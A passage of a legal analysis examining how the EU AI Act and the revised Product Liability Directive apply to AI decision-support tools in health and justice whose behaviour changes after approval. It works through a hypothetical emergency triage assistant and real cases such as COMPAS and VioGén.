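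The monthly sample is a weak safeguard against rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 2,000 renewals in a month and an update makes 4 of them dangerous. If doctors review 5%, they have about an 81% chance of seeing none of the 4. If they review 10%, the chance is still about 66%.

The contract obliges Doctronic to follow any other safeguards the policy office prescribes, so the office could demand more without renegotiating. The state's slides for the medical board mention assessing model drift only as part of a long-term idea for regulating AI. Restarting Phase 1 after every update would be safest, but it would be slow and expensive for a company that updates often. A cheaper test would run the old and new versions on the same logged cases and have doctors review every case in which the decisions differ. The logged patients answered the old version's questions, so this test would miss changes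 in what the chatbot asks. Doctors would also need to check some live conversations with the new version.

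## The EU AI Act's duties for systems that change after approval

Utah's contract lets Doctronic update its chatbot without announcing the update or testing it first. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, will require the provider of a high-risk system to keep checking it for as long as people use it, and some changes will require a new assessment. These requirements do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Once they apply, authorities can fine a company that breaks them up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act does not provide for compensation, so an injured patient has to claim damages under other laws.

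### Which systems are high-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be classified as high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent check under EU product law before sale, or because its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses. The table shows which ground applies to decision support in health and justice, with the dates for each ground from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

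| System | Ground | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Software for diagnosis or treatment that needs an independent check as a medical device | Product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Triage of emergency patients | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim, or of offending | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

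The invented triage assistant probably belongs in the first two rows, since it is very likely a medical device as well. The 2026 amendments require such a system to go through the medical device assessment but do not settle which date applies to it. The earlier date is the more natural reading, because being a medical device does not take a system off the Annex III list.

Some systems like those in the American and Spanish cases could fall outside these duties. Annex III covers tools with which public authorities decide who gets healthcare benefits, and tools that assess risk or set prices for health insurance. A program like nH Predict might fit neither category if a private European insurer used it to stop paying for a nursing stay. VioGén assesses a woman's risk of becoming a victim, which is on the list, but it may not be AI in the Act's sense. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the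 AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition, which requires a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". VioGén's weights and cut-offs are fixed, but researchers derived the weights from data, so whether it meets the definition is arguable.

The Act exempts an Annex III system that does not materially influence a decision, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Software that sorts a court's files by date would qualify. The exemption will rarely apply to risk scores. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines say that a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not preparatory, and that one that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health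 or behaviour, and nearly every score in the earlier cases does this.

Summaries are harder to classify. Suppose a program condenses each defendant's file to one page and makes no recommendation. The provider might decide that this task is preparatory, and the Act lets it make that assessment itself. If an update made the program mention previous convictions more often and family circumstances less often, judges could become harsher without seeing a score. The provider would have to reconsider its classification only if it noticed the change.

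Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls this individual criminal offence risk assessment or prediction, but the ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. COMPAS would probably be high-risk rather than illegal if it were used in the EU, since it draws on a criminal record and the judge has the evidence in the case. Retraining could make a legal tool illegal. For example, if a police model that relied mostly on reported incidents learned to rely on age, address and debts instead, the force using it might break the law even though the model's output looked the same.

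### The postponement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the new dates. Without it, the duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. The EU did not postpone the chapter on monitoring systems in use and reporting incidents, but those duties are delayed in practice because they apply only to high-risk systems, and no system has that status until the classification rules start.

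The Omnibus takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach and leaves the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Medical devices, which were a point of dispute, remain directly covered, so their makers must meet both the AI Act and the EU's device rules. As a concession, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection. It can limit duties such as risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy, but not monitoring in use or incident reporting. Mondaq called the result a partial compromise. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes a separate Commission proposal of December 2025 that would amend the same list again to give medical devices the treatment machinery has now received.

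The Act applies to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus explains that one unit on the market before that date is enough for later units of the same model to qualify, so a company that sells its first triage assistant just before the deadline can go on selling that model for years without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a design change, but those sold to private hospitals have no such deadline. The rule gives providers a reason to avoid changing old systems, which prevents some shifts in behaviour but also discourages repairs. If VioGén counts as AI, Spain has until August 2030 to comply, unless it introduces its planned new indicators after 2 December 2027 and they amount to a significant change.

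The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the authorities meant to enforce the Act. Companies would have had to spend more to meet requirements that nobody had yet spelled out. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Raposo, a law professor, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the delay only gives the EU more time without fixing this.

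People go on being scored while the Act's duties are delayed. That is a good argument against delaying the duties to keep logs and compare results between groups of patients, which don't depend on standards and could have started on time. The argument is weak for independent checks, which need standards to check against and would be worth little if rushed. Hospital patients lose less from the delay than defendants or victims of violence, because medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products and report deaths. Apart from data protection law, no comparable regime covers police software.

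### Duties that last as long as the system

Under Article 9, a provider must run a risk management process throughout a system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider the effect on vulnerable groups, test the system against measures and thresholds it sets in advance, and update the analysis using what it learns from the system's use. Of the Act's duties, this comes closest to requiring a check for shifts in moral stance, but the provider chooses what to measure.

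High-risk systems must log events automatically, partly to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for a dispute about a change, since a claimant needs records from both before and after it. If a patient dies three months after an update and her family finds a lawyer four months later, a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted every log from the old version.

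Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must state that level and the metric used in the instructions. For systems that keep learning in use, the European Commission's *Article 15* page also lists a duty to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the data from which the system later learns. For example, patients whom a triage assistant ranks low see a doctor later, so their records may show fewer urgent treatments, and a model trained on those records will rank similar patients lower still. Suppose the model classes half of patients over 80 as urgent, and each quarterly retraining cuts that share by a tenth. No single retraining would lower the share by more than five points, so a provider that compares each version only with the previous one could approve all four, even though the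 share would fall to 33% over the year.

Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* reproduces the Act's explanation that this monitoring is especially important for systems that keep learning, and that it should not cover the sensitive operational data of police forces. A company that sells a risk score to the police may therefore never learn what happened to the people it scored, unless the force studies this itself.

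The Omnibus weakened this duty. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template listing what every monitoring plan had to contain. Instead, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union wanted providers to be able to fit the plan to their own organisation. But providers may ignore a voluntary template, whereas a binding one could have required results broken down by age, sex and other characteristics.

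Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report an incident once they establish a link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* gives the maximum reporting times as 15 days in general, 10 days after a death and 2 days for the most widespread incidents. Before it informs the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This may be the article's most useful rule for software that can change overnight, because a provider could otherwise respond to a death by releasing a new version. The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025.

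### When a change requires a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this itself for nearly all Annex III systems, but an independent certifier, called a notified body, is involved for most medical software. Because the assessment covers the system only as it was when assessed, the Act needs a rule for when the assessment stops being valid.

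That rule depends on whether a modification is substantial. A change made after a system goes on the market is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment.

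Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

The Act's provision for changes described in advance resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan. But the FDA reads every plan, whereas for an Annex III system that is not also a product, perhaps nobody outside the company will read the description of future changes before an accident. The FDA also expects a test protocol with pass marks, while the Act's wording is looser. A lenient assessor might accept "We retrain the model every three months on the latest records", but a strict one would ask how much the results may change, for whom,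 and compared with which version. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, deals entirely with substantial modification and its effects on the companies involved, which suggests that the Act leaves a lot open.

The meaning of "continue to learn" is also unclear. A model that adjusts itself after each patient clearly continues to learn, but one that engineers retrain and release four times a year may not, since each release stays fixed until the next. This ambiguity matters less than it seems, because a planned retraining is not a substantial modification under the general definition either.

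Someone other than the provider can change a system after approval. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that, under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A hospital that moves a threshold within the range the instructions allow has not substantially modified the system, but one that fine-tunes the model on its own admissions may have become the provider, with the duty to carry out a conformity assessment and monitor the modified system. A hospital that asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank its emergency patients may also have become the provider.

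The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system under the Act. Since the Omnibus, it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and chatbot companies can easily write this into their terms. The hospital would then be the provider of a system it could not properly examine.

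### Whether staff can catch a shift

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* sets out the deployer's duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Merely signing off on a system's output does not meet these duties. The Omnibus softened a related duty, so organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, but must still take measures to support that understanding.

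Experiments give reason to doubt that competent people will do what Article 14 expects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct grade.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
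|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Only five of the 27 radiologists were in that group, so its figure is a rough estimate.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations put clinicians on their guard against a biased model. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge why patients were struggling to breathe. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one, such as a model that reported pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw a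 heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased models, these parts were often irrelevant to the illness. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the heat map, and the difference between that and the 11.3-point fall without it could have been chance.

However, in three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, people followed an algorithm's advice no more than identical advice from a human expert (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*). This suggests that the problem extends to advice from any source, but it does not show that people resist bad advice. A hospital would not rely on one nurse to notice that a consultant's attitude to elderly patients had gradually changed.

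Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine why the Act makes providers enable awareness of automation bias, and find that the Act splits responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers. Judging by the written warnings in the American bail experiment, awareness is a weak remedy. An expert in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot provide effective oversight, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms look safe. He would make institutions justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

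Human oversight under Article 14 can catch individual errors. The very experienced radiologists corrected many wrong suggestions, and without them every one would have stood. But a shift in moral stance is visible only across many patients, and the person overseeing the system under Article 14 sees one patient at a time.

### The triage assistant, party by party

Suppose the hospital buys the hypothetical triage assistant as a new product in January 2029, when all the Act's duties apply. In June, the provider releases the update that favours patients with more years left to live, and a patient over 80 dies after a longer wait.

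The provider still achieves the 91% accuracy declared in its instructions. If its monitoring plan tracks the same figure, it will record the update as successful. Whether it should have sought a new assessment depends on how the change came about. If its engineers deliberately added expected years of life to the ranking and the provider left this out of the documentation, the change was unplanned. The provider would say that the change affected neither the system's purpose nor its compliance. A regulator could answer that anyone would foresee longer waits for old people under such a ranking, that Article 9 required an analysis of that risk, and that the system stopped complying when the provider released it without one. The regulator has the better argument, but it would first have to learn of the change. If the model picked up the preference through retraining described in advance in the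 documentation, the provider could claim that the change was planned, as it could under an FDA plan.

The supplier's position depends on its contract with the provider. The Act requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply, and the Omnibus expressly extends this requirement to companies that supply AI models. If the supplier changed its language model in June without telling anyone, the provider would still have to answer to the regulator for the assistant, and could blame the supplier only if the agreement required notice of updates.

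The hospital must use the assistant as instructed, assign trained staff, monitor it according to the instructions, and stop using it if there is reason to think patients are at risk. If the instructions mention only accuracy, a hospital that checks accuracy has probably met its monitoring duty. Under Article 27, hospitals that are public bodies or provide public services must also assess, before first use, which groups an Annex III system could harm and how, and must update the assessment when the facts change. A hospital that had named older patients in its assessment would have had a reason to compare their waits before and after June. The Omnibus also lets deployers use specially protected data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias where strictly necessary, but it states that they are not obliged to.

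The Act places no duties on the nurse personally, and she could not have found the change anyway. Suppose waiting times for patients over 80 vary with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. By the rule that a test reliably detects shifts of 2.8 standard errors, comparing n patients before an update with n after it will reveal a difference of about

2.8 × 60 × √(2/n) minutes

A nurse who kept perfect notes on 25 such patients in each period could reliably detect a change in waiting time as small as about 48 minutes. The hospital, with 300 patients in each period, could detect a change as small as about 14 minutes, so it would very probably have detected the 20 minutes that the update added. The calculation is quick, but someone must have decided to record waiting time by age. The Act doesn't mention that measure, so a provider could follow its monitoring plan faithfully and still miss the shift.

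After the death, the patient's family can complain to the national authority, and the provider may have to report. Because the assistant is a medical device, any report of the death falls under device law, and the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. activeMind.legal's *Article 73* describes a similar limit for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties. It is uncertain whether longer waits for older patients are such a breach. EU directives forbid discrimination by race and sex in access to services, but the directive on age covers only work. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids age discrimination, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law, and it is debatable whether a hospital queue meets that condition. If the update had made women or an ethnic minority wait longer, the provider would have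 had a much clearer duty to report it.

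## The EU Product Liability Directive and claims over learned behaviour

Authorities can fine a provider under the AI Act, but the dead patient's family would need another law to get compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for deaths and injuries that their defective products cause, whether or not anyone was careless. It replaces a directive from 1985 and ends an old doubt by counting software and AI systems as products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market from that day. (The original text started a day later. The EU corrected it in May 2026, but some law firms still give the old date.)

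Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as a new one. A change made after the deadline can therefore bring an older product under the new law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. A single update could do this to a triage assistant that a hospital bought in 2025. For a high-risk system, the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification would presumably apply. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the risk.

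### Software, services and information

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) opens with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret its articles. The recitals treat software as a product whether it is stored on a device, accessed through the cloud or supplied by subscription, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. OpenAI therefore could not avoid product liability in Europe by describing ChatGPT as a service, as it has tried to do in California.

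Information is still not a product, and the recitals give e-books and media files as examples. A provider of decision support may argue that its advice is information and therefore not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on a case against an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

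The comparison fits a triage assistant poorly. A running program, not a writer, produced the ranking that left the old woman waiting, and the recitals include software because it can cause damage "through its execution". A chatbot that gives a patient bad medical advice in prose is closer to the newspaper. Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt*, an Austrian news report, correctly says that a wrong chatbot answer will not be enough by itself for a claim, because the claimant also needs a safety defect and an injury. But the Court of Justice will probably have to draw the line between advice and a faulty product.

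The Directive does not cover free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for it. A hospital that downloads an open model and makes its own triage tool may also be liable, because the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. This could apply to public hospitals too, because according to the recitals, making a product for a publicly funded service counts as economic activity.

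### Who is liable after a change

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer's responsibility largely ended when the product left the factory, but the new rules extend it for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates, even if it never sends one. It also controls any component or modification that it authorises or consents to. The table applies these rules to the ways a triage assistant's moral stance can shift.

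| What changed | Who is liable as manufacturer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider issued an update | Provider | The provider supplied it |
| The supplier altered its language model | Provider, and the supplier if its model was defective | The provider built the model into its product |
| The assistant kept learning in use | Provider | The provider can still update it |
| The hospital retrained it with the provider's consent | Provider | Modifications the provider allows stay within its control |
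| The hospital retrained it without consent | Hospital, if the modification was substantial | The provider did not control the modification |
| The patients changed and the software did not | Provider, if safety required an update | The provider could have supplied one |

The fourth row will matter to companies that invite local training, as Epic does with its second sepsis model. A company that designs its product for local training has probably consented to every hospital's version. On the fifth row, Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that users who train an AI on their own data could well be liable as manufacturers. The last row is the least certain, because the recitals discuss missing updates mainly in connection with security flaws and add that the Directive does not itself oblige anyone to provide updates.

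If the provider is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, and they can argue afterwards about how to share the cost. Using the assistant does not by itself make the nurse or the hospital liable under the directive, but national negligence law still applies to them.

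### Whether a changed ranking is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or "that a person is entitled to expect". The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what this patient or this hospital expected. Article 7 requires a court to consider circumstances including how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable use, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The court must also consider the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control, so it can judge the assistant as it was in June and not only as it was when the hospital bought it.

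Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Matthias argued that nobody could justly be blamed for what a learning machine does, because its behaviour is unpredictable. Under EU law, the company that chose to sell such a machine must pay for the harm whether or not it was to blame.

A court cannot determine from this how long a woman of 85 should wait, and no EU safety rule fixes the order of an emergency queue. The provider has a serious argument that its product became safer overall, and that the public cannot be entitled to expect the worse of two queues. If 100 patients over 80 wait 20 minutes longer and the hospital has the same number of doctors, the other 900 wait about two minutes less on average. If delays used to contribute to three deaths a year in each group, and now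 contribute to five among the older patients and none among the rest, the total has fallen from six to five.

The family can reply that the provider sold the assistant as a tool for ranking patients by how soon a doctor should see them, not by how many years they have left to live. The provider also measures the assistant's accuracy against the judgement of senior doctors, and by that measure it now puts 25 of every 100 patients over 80 in the wrong category. A court can use the provider's own measure as its standard if there is none in statute. The court may also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm fails to do so. The recitals mention smoke alarms, and an assistant that leaves an urgent patient in the queue fails in a similar way.

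The family cannot win merely by showing that the old version was better, because under Article 7 a better product, including an update, does not by itself make another one defective. The old error rate of 9% is still useful evidence of what patients could reasonably expect.

The family has the stronger case in this example, mainly because the provider changed what the ranking meant and told nobody. If the provider had announced the change and the hospital had adopted it after an open debate, the assistant would have done what it was sold to do, and the family's complaint would be about the hospital's policy. A harder case is the update that left the error rate for older patients unchanged but ranked more of them too low. The family would then need a professional standard for how many urgent patients a triage system may miss. Some such standards exist. American trauma surgeons, for instance,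 aim to under-triage no more than about 5% of severely injured patients. Where there is no standard, the judge would have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

No court has yet ruled on claims over learned behaviour under the directive. Whether algorithmic bias or a wrong autonomous decision should count as a defect is an open question in British law, according to Bird & Bird's *Law Commission announces review of the UK’s product liability regime*, and it is just as open in the EU.

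### The family's claim, from filing to judgment

Suppose the hospital bought the assistant in January 2029, the update came in June, and the patient died soon afterwards. Her family must sue within three years of the day they knew, or should have known, about the death, the defect and the company responsible. If they learn of the update only in 2031, the three years may start then. They must also sue within ten years of the product's arrival on the market. This limit restarts after a substantial modification and rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

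At first they know only that she waited a long time, though her medical notes may suggest that she was sicker than her place in the queue implied. This can be enough under Article 9, which lets a claimant ask the court to order disclosure after presenting facts and evidence that make the claim plausible. They would want the dates of each version, the test results, the records of her visit, and the error rates by age before and after June. The provider cannot refuse just because it never calculated error rates by age, since the recitals say disclosure can include new documents that the defendant compiles from evidence it already has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read them. Loomis never obtained this kind of disclosure about COMPAS, and the American court in the UnitedHealth case refused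 the patients the program's code and data.

If the provider disobeys an order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the provider has. If the provider deleted the old version of the system in the ordinary course of business before anyone complained, the deletion alone does not create a presumption. The court does presume a defect if the provider failed to build in the logging that the law requires.

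The burden of proving a defect starts with the family, and error rates of 9% and 25% might be enough to meet it. Otherwise, the court must presume a defect if the family shows that the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a duty under the AI Act to analyse foreseeable risks. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, but the recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, which is very different from a plausible-looking list of patients.

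The last presumption is the most important for learned systems. It applies if technical or scientific complexity would make proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Machine learning is listed in the recitals as a source of this difficulty, and the family need not explain how the assistant works or why that makes proof hard. Showing that a defect is likely is a meaningfully lower standard than the high degree of probability that civil courts in many EU countries normally demand. The provider can contest any of these points, including whether the difficulty is excessive.

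One family's successful claim can also help later claimants, because a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The Court of Justice first accepted this for pacemakers. The rule could work well here because every hospital running the June version has the same software, except where a hospital has trained its own copy.

**Proving that the update caused her death.** Without help, the family would probably fail to prove this. The error rates imply a 64% chance that the update put her in the wrong category. If doctors think she had a 60% chance of surviving with prompt treatment, and the two probabilities are independent, the chance that the update caused her death is 0.64 × 0.60, or about 38%. That falls short even of the English standard of proof, which is more likely than not.

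Article 10 changes the result, because once the family has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect". Death after delayed emergency care plausibly qualifies, although under the recitals courts should rely mainly on similar cases, and there will be few at first. To rebut the presumption, the provider has to show that the defect made no difference. It could call a doctor to testify that the patient would have died anyway, or run her details many times through the old version and show that it ranked her just as low. Under ordinary rules of proof, losing the old version usually hurts the claimant. Here the provider could not use the second defence without it, so providers have a good reason to keep old models.

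The provider gains little by blaming the nurse, because its liability to the family is not reduced when someone else's act or omission contributed to the death. This is the opposite of Elish's moral crumple zone. A court could reduce the award only if the patient herself, or someone for whom she was responsible, had been careless.

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The assistant in this example worked well in January, so the defect did arise later. But Article 11 removes this defence when the defect results from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, a substantial modification, or a failure to supply updates needed for safety. The recitals extend this to machine-learning algorithms, so the provider cannot use the defence on the ground that the system learned the preference after sale.

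**The development-risk defence.** A manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew. The relevant period can include the whole time the product stayed within the manufacturer's control. Because the test is whether the defect could be discovered, it is not enough for a provider to show that nobody can foresee what a retrained model will do. Comparing waiting times by age is simple arithmetic, so the defence should fail here and for most shifts that show up in routine statistics.

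The defence that a defect was undiscoverable might succeed for a harm caused by a combination of circumstances nobody would think to test, like the lawnmower noise and personal preferences that confused the lifting robot in Porter's example. The outcome is less certain for a very rare error. If 4,000 cases are needed to reveal the error and the system has handled only 1,000, the provider would argue that it was undiscoverable, and the family would answer that the method existed and the provider could have run more tests.

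The family can recover financial losses from the death, such as funeral costs and, if national law allows, money the patient would have contributed to their support. Payment for her pain or their grief also depends on national law. A woman of 85 rarely supports anyone financially, so in a country with modest awards for grief, an update that shortens the lives of old patients may cost its provider much less than one that harms parents of young children. Neither national law nor a contract can cap the total, so a clause like Doctronic's $200 limit would have no effect on an injured patient's claim under the Directive.

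### Harms that give no claim

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. The recitals state that discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss "should not by themselves trigger liability". The Directive does not list detention as damage either.

Suppose an outdated risk score contributes to a man's detention for 90 days before trial, and he loses his job and €6,000 in wages. Under the Directive, he cannot claim against the score's maker for the detention, the job or the wages, even if the score was defective. If a psychiatrist diagnoses depression caused by the detention, he can claim for the depression and for earnings he loses through it, but still not for the €6,000 he lost because he was detained.

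Other laws may help him, but mostly against the state, and they would be hard to use against the company that built the score. The European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to compensation for unlawful detention, but a detention that a judge properly ordered does not become unlawful just because a score was wrong. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, he can claim compensation if the authorities processed his data unlawfully, which may include using inaccurate data. If he can show that the score disadvantaged his ethnic group, he may also have a claim under discrimination law.

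The Lokken family's American contract claim over their insurer's use of nH Predict covers the cost of care but probably not a death. Under the Directive, a European family whose insurer used a similar forecast could claim nothing for the bills alone, but relatives of a patient who went without care and died could sue over the death.

A woman attacked after VioGén rated her risk as low has suffered a kind of harm the Directive covers. Spain's Interior Ministry develops the software for its own use, which could make it a manufacturer, though it would argue that police protection is not a commercial activity. Spanish claimants may not need to litigate this point, because they can already claim compensation from the state without proving that the software was defective.

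### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive on the same day in September 2022, for fault-based claims. It would have applied to users of AI, such as hospitals, as well as to providers. It would have covered any damage that national law recognises, which could include discrimination and lost income. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, traces the idea to a 2017 European Parliament resolution that found ordinary liability rules inadequate for robots that learn from their own experience.

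The proposal would have given courts two main powers: to order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and to presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. For example, if the family had shown that the hospital ignored an instruction to check waiting times, that this probably affected the ranking, and that the ranking caused the death, the court would have presumed that the hospital's neglect led to the ranking.

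The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Micallef Grimaud links the decision to a wider worry about over-regulation that followed the US turn to deregulation. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already dealt with the same issues, and that a third law would add cost and uncertainty. The presumption was also open to a fair objection, because it left claimants to prove both the fault and the causal link between the AI's output and the damage, which are the two hardest steps.

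Axel Voss, the German conservative who was leading the Parliament's work on the proposal, objected to the withdrawal, as did consumer organisations. Their strongest point was that product liability does not cover claims against a hospital that merely uses a system carelessly, or claims for lost money or liberty. Without common rules, those claims depend on 27 national laws.

People harmed by decision support probably lost less than this suggests. According to its recitals, the proposal did not need to cover damage from a human decision where the AI had only given advice, because the claimant could trace the harm to the human. This would often have applied to a nurse who calls patients in or a judge who reads a score. The Commission seems to have assumed that human decisions are easy to trace and judge, but the COMPAS and UnitedHealth disputes make that hard to believe. The proposal would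 have been more useful to people whom a machine turned down without human review.

### Which countries are ready

Days before the deadline, at least five of the 27 member states had passed laws implementing the directive. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by the late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October. Latvia's parliament adopted its law two days later, according to the Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. Other states may have followed, since the Dutch and Slovak bills were already in parliament in the summer.

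Several countries will almost certainly be late in passing the Directive into national law. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Ireland had published no draft by the same date, although its government said it would meet the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). In the summer, Reed Smith had found no public sign of progress in Spain, Greece, Portugal, Luxembourg or Malta. Until a country passes its law, an injured person cannot normally enforce the Directive against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

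The new national laws are meant to be uniform, but they differ on points that matter to people harmed by AI. Finland will keep its exclusion of the development-risk defence, so manufacturers there will be liable even for defects nobody could have discovered. Hungary restricts the defence for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden also propose to apply the presumptions where proof is difficult, without requiring "excessive" difficulty. The law firm Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive permits this.

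Germany has gone furthest on disclosure of evidence. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) summarises a parliamentary hearing held in April. A representative of the chambers of commerce warned that weak trade-secret protection would hurt German industry. The consumer federation wanted disclosure before a lawsuit begins, and a compensation fund if experience showed a need for one. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for early disclosure, because the prospect of a court order would push companies to show their evidence anyway, if only to deter hopeless claims.

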